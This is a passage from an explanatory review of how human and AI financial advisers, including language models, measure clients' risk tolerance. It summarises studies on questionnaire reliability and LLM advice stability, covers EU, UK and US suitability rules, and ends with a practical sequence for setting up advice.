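where s² is the variance of the client's mistakes, δ is the accepted chance of error and g is the gap between neighbouring values. With the mistakes they simulated, a gap of 0.1 and a 5% chance of error, that comes to about 25,000 choices. The program does well with five because a slightly wrong estimate leads to a slightly wrong portfolio, which costs the client little.

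These results assume that a client's choices are right on average, so that her mistakes cancel out. They don't cancel out in a panic, when she is most likely to err towards selling. Yet the program has to ask her during market turbulence to learn her attitude to it. The average of five choices made in a panic would then look like a precise measure of her risk aversion. Alsabah and colleagues say their analysis extends to clients who consistently err in one direction, but the program would need an estimate of how large their errors are.

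In *PreFER*, Wang and Wong (2026) propose that clients score recommendations instead of choosing portfolios. The program presents an investment as possible gains and losses with their probabilities, and the client rates how well it suits her and says whether it is too bold or too cautious. The program then updates its estimate and makes another recommendation. Wang and Wong prove that, under their assumptions, the chance of an acceptable recommendation approaches certainty with more rounds, even if the scores contain errors. They haven't tested the method on people, and the client still gives her score before she has lost any money.

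People may also approve of a recommendation because it flatters them. In *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee, 2024), 238 people played a simulated investment game and then received made-up predictions about their future investing. Those who received favourable predictions rated them as more valid, reliable and personal than the other participants rated theirs. If a program tells a client that she is a disciplined long-term investor, her agreement is weak evidence that she will keep her investments in a crash.

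### Language models as advisers

A language model can ask follow-up questions in ordinary language, which should make it better than a form at resolving conflicts. By default, though, it tends to rely heavily on one answer. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, gave four GPT models 1,000 invented client profiles and asked for portfolios built from 20 products. They then fitted simpler statistical models to see which client characteristics predicted the recommendations. For most of the GPT models, stated risk tolerance accounted for 57% to 88% of the predictive weight, and income hardly mattered. For the largest model, GPT-5.4, the weight was more evenly distributed across characteristics.

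In *Same Person, Different Advice*, seven newer models advised 800 real American households twice, once with the person's 2007 answer about risk and once with the 2009 answer, keeping the rest of the profile the same. When the two answers differed, the recommended share of stocks changed by 24 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model. Repeating an identical prompt changed it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points.

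Some movement is reasonable, because the answer does contain information. The audit estimates how much with a formula from test theory:

weight on a change in the answer = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²).

Here ρ is the answer's reliability (0.47), and R² is the share of its variation that facts such as age and income predict (0.21). The result is 0.33, so a one-level change in her answer should move the estimate of her attitude by a third of a level. Under the audit's assumptions about how each model turns attitudes into portfolios, the advice moved 2.4 to 3.3 times as much as it should have. The excess would be smaller if some of the changes between 2007 and 2009 were real.

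Warning the models that the answer was unreliable made most models' advice more stable, but it had a serious side effect. The average stock allocation recommended to clients who had refused all financial risk rose from 4% to 22%. That is a sensible correction if a client ticked the wrong box, but it overrides her wishes if she meant her answer, and a single answer can't show which is the case.

Asking the client about a changed answer can distinguish a slip from a deliberate change. In a further test with 200 of the households, the models saw the client's previous answer and a new one that was one level away. When they advised at once, this difference moved the recommendation by 33.5 points on average. When the adviser first asked about the change and the client said she had picked the wrong statement, the advice ended up 1.9 points from where it would have been without the slip. If she said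 the change was deliberate, the models followed it fully, whereas the noise warning roughly halved their response to deliberate changes.

This test is a best case, because the researchers wrote both the question and the clients' unambiguous replies. Real clients may not know why they answered differently. But the test supports asking clients what they stand by, and it shows that models can use the reply.

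### Keeping the contradiction on file

A model that works with a client over months also needs a record of what the client said and did. Sawant's *High-Stakes Personalization* (2026) describes InvestMate, a system he built to help individuals manage their portfolios. If an investor says she never buys more of a stock while it is plunging but repeatedly does so, the system stores both her stated rule and her behaviour without deciding which reflects her real preference.

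For each holding, InvestMate also records why she bought it and what would prove her wrong. It warns her when her actions depart from those reasons, for example when she keeps a stock after one of her conditions for selling has been met. This suits the problem of outdated plans because it checks new information against the reasons for the plan as well as against a price limit. Sawant reports that such a reminder made a purchase during a geopolitical crisis less impulsive, but he offers no controlled test. He also leaves open when a system should defer to the investor and when it should push back.

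An alternative to asking a client questions is to have a model predict what she will do from her account records. *Beyond Behavioral Accuracy* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested such predictions on 80 people who traded with virtual money at live market prices. Each day, models received a person's profile, holdings, recent trades and browsing, and predicted what that person would do the next day.

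None of the seven models reliably beat the assumption that people would carry on as they had recently. On 79.8% of days, that assumption correctly predicted whether someone would trade, compared with 79.2% for the most accurate model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Since people didn't trade on three-quarters of days, always predicting no trade would have been right 75% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted a trade on only 35% of the days when people traded. On days when people only sold, the models predicted this at most 8% of the time, although sales are what an adviser most wants to foresee in a crash.

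Participants also rated GPT-5.6 Sol's explanations from 1 to 5. On average, they gave 3.40 for how well an explanation matched their general strategy and 2.43 for how well it matched their reasons for the particular decision. A model may therefore describe a client convincingly and still be wrong about her next trade.

Models are also inconsistent when they estimate a person's preferences from a written description. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models about flights, apartments and hotels in two ways. Suppose a model estimates that a traveller would pay at most $450 for flight A and $500 for flight B, and the tickets cost $300 and $320. Flight A would leave her $150 better off and flight B $180. If we ask directly how much B's price could rise before she had no preference between the flights, the model should answer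 $30.

The two methods disagreed by more than chance in 42% to 88% of comparisons, depending on the model, and clearly favoured opposite options in 2% to 12.5%. No single set of values fitted all the answers from any one model. Nobody in this study chose investments, and people are inconsistent too. But an agent that estimates a client's r by asking a model what she would prefer, without any input from her, may get a number that depends on the wording of the question.

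### What the rules require

In the EU, a firm that gives investment advice or manages portfolios must assess whether an investment suits the client, even if a program does the work. ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, explains what it expects in its *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements* (2023). Firms need information about the client's knowledge and experience, her financial situation (including her ability to bear losses) and her objectives (including her risk tolerance). Their questions should be specific and clear, and the layout shouldn't steer her towards an answer. Firms should also consider showing her examples of possible losses and returns and assessing how she responds.

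A robo-adviser must also tell the client how far humans are involved, whether her answers are the only basis for the advice, and when it will update her information. Firms may not leave the client to judge whether a product is suitable, for instance by making her confirm that it is. She can state her own risk tolerance, but the firm remains responsible for what it recommends.

Under a planned EU reform, advisers will no longer have to assess a client's knowledge and experience when they recommend diversified, simple and cost-efficient products, according to A&O Shearman's *Council of EU and EP reach provisional agreement*. They will still have to assess risk tolerance. The European Commission's *Request to ESMA for technical advice* (2026) expected final votes by the end of 2026 and application from July 2029. Without the knowledge check, advisers would have one fewer opportunity to notice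 that a client has misunderstood the risks she was asked about.

The UK kept the EU's suitability test after leaving the EU, including the duty to consider both risk tolerance and the ability to bear losses. The UK regulator's handbook website hosts ESMA's 2018 guidelines, which already cover robo-advice. The later EU revision doesn't bind British firms.

Since 2020, Regulation Best Interest has required brokers in the United States to have a reasonable basis for believing that a recommendation is in a retail client's best interest, given a profile that includes her age, finances, time horizon, need for ready cash and risk tolerance. Registered investment advisers, including robo-advisers, owe their clients a fiduciary duty. In 2017, Securities and Exchange Commission staff suggested that robo-advisers write clear questions and find ways to catch inconsistent answers. Ross and Lo argue that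 advice driven by a single answer fails the legal standard of suitability, though this is their interpretation, not a regulator's ruling.

None of these regimes sets a minimum reliability for a questionnaire or settles whether a firm should follow the client's answers or her trades. *Same Person, Different Advice* proposes that firms report how much a recommendation would change if the client answered again. This test would be cheap for automated advice, since the whole audit and its checks, apart from the clarification test, cost about $98 in fees.

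### A practical sequence

The evidence supports the following order for an adviser or a program. Researchers have tested parts of it but not the whole.

1. **Work out what she can afford to lose.** If the client needs $60,000 of her $200,000 in two years, that money should stay out of stocks whatever her risk tolerance. A model may neglect this step, as Ross and Lo's results on income suggest, so a firm should build the limit into its software.

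2. **Correct her picture of the market before asking about risk.** Sampling simulated returns made the Zurich students less pessimistic about losses, but the client should see monthly results as well as yearly ones.

3. **Ask several separate questions about money.** If one question has a reliability of 0.47, the average of three equally good ones with independent errors has a reliability of 0.73. At least one should name specific gains and losses, since such questions predicted investments best in the German experiment.

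4. **Ask about a market fall, and why she would react as she says.** The answers should include calling the adviser, which about half of the British respondents chose when they could. Her forecast belongs in the file too, so that the adviser doesn't later mistake a change in her beliefs for a change in her risk tolerance.

5. **Use a task to check her understanding.** If it points to a very different portfolio, as it does for the client with 2 and 6, the adviser should go through one of her choices with her. She may have misread the odds, or she may realise that she dislikes losses more than she thought. Until this is clear, the higher cost of too much risk favours a portfolio below 77%.

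6. **Write down a plan and what would justify changing it.** A lost job or a new date for retirement should reopen the plan, while a price fall alone should lead to a conversation first. A reminder may not be enough, given how many people ignored their non-binding limits. A waiting period before large sales might work better, but the coin-flip experiments did not test one.

7. **Ask again when something conflicts.** People often answer the same question differently the second time, so a new answer should prompt a question before it moves the portfolio. The same applies when she places an order that contradicts her plan. If she confirms the change after seeing the facts, the adviser should act on it.

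A model's description of its own risk attitude poorly predicts its choices, so a firm that lets an AI agent trade without approval should also set the permitted range of stocks outside the model and test the agent's actual orders in simulated crashes. If an order would fall outside that range or contradict something the client has confirmed, the agent should stop and ask her.
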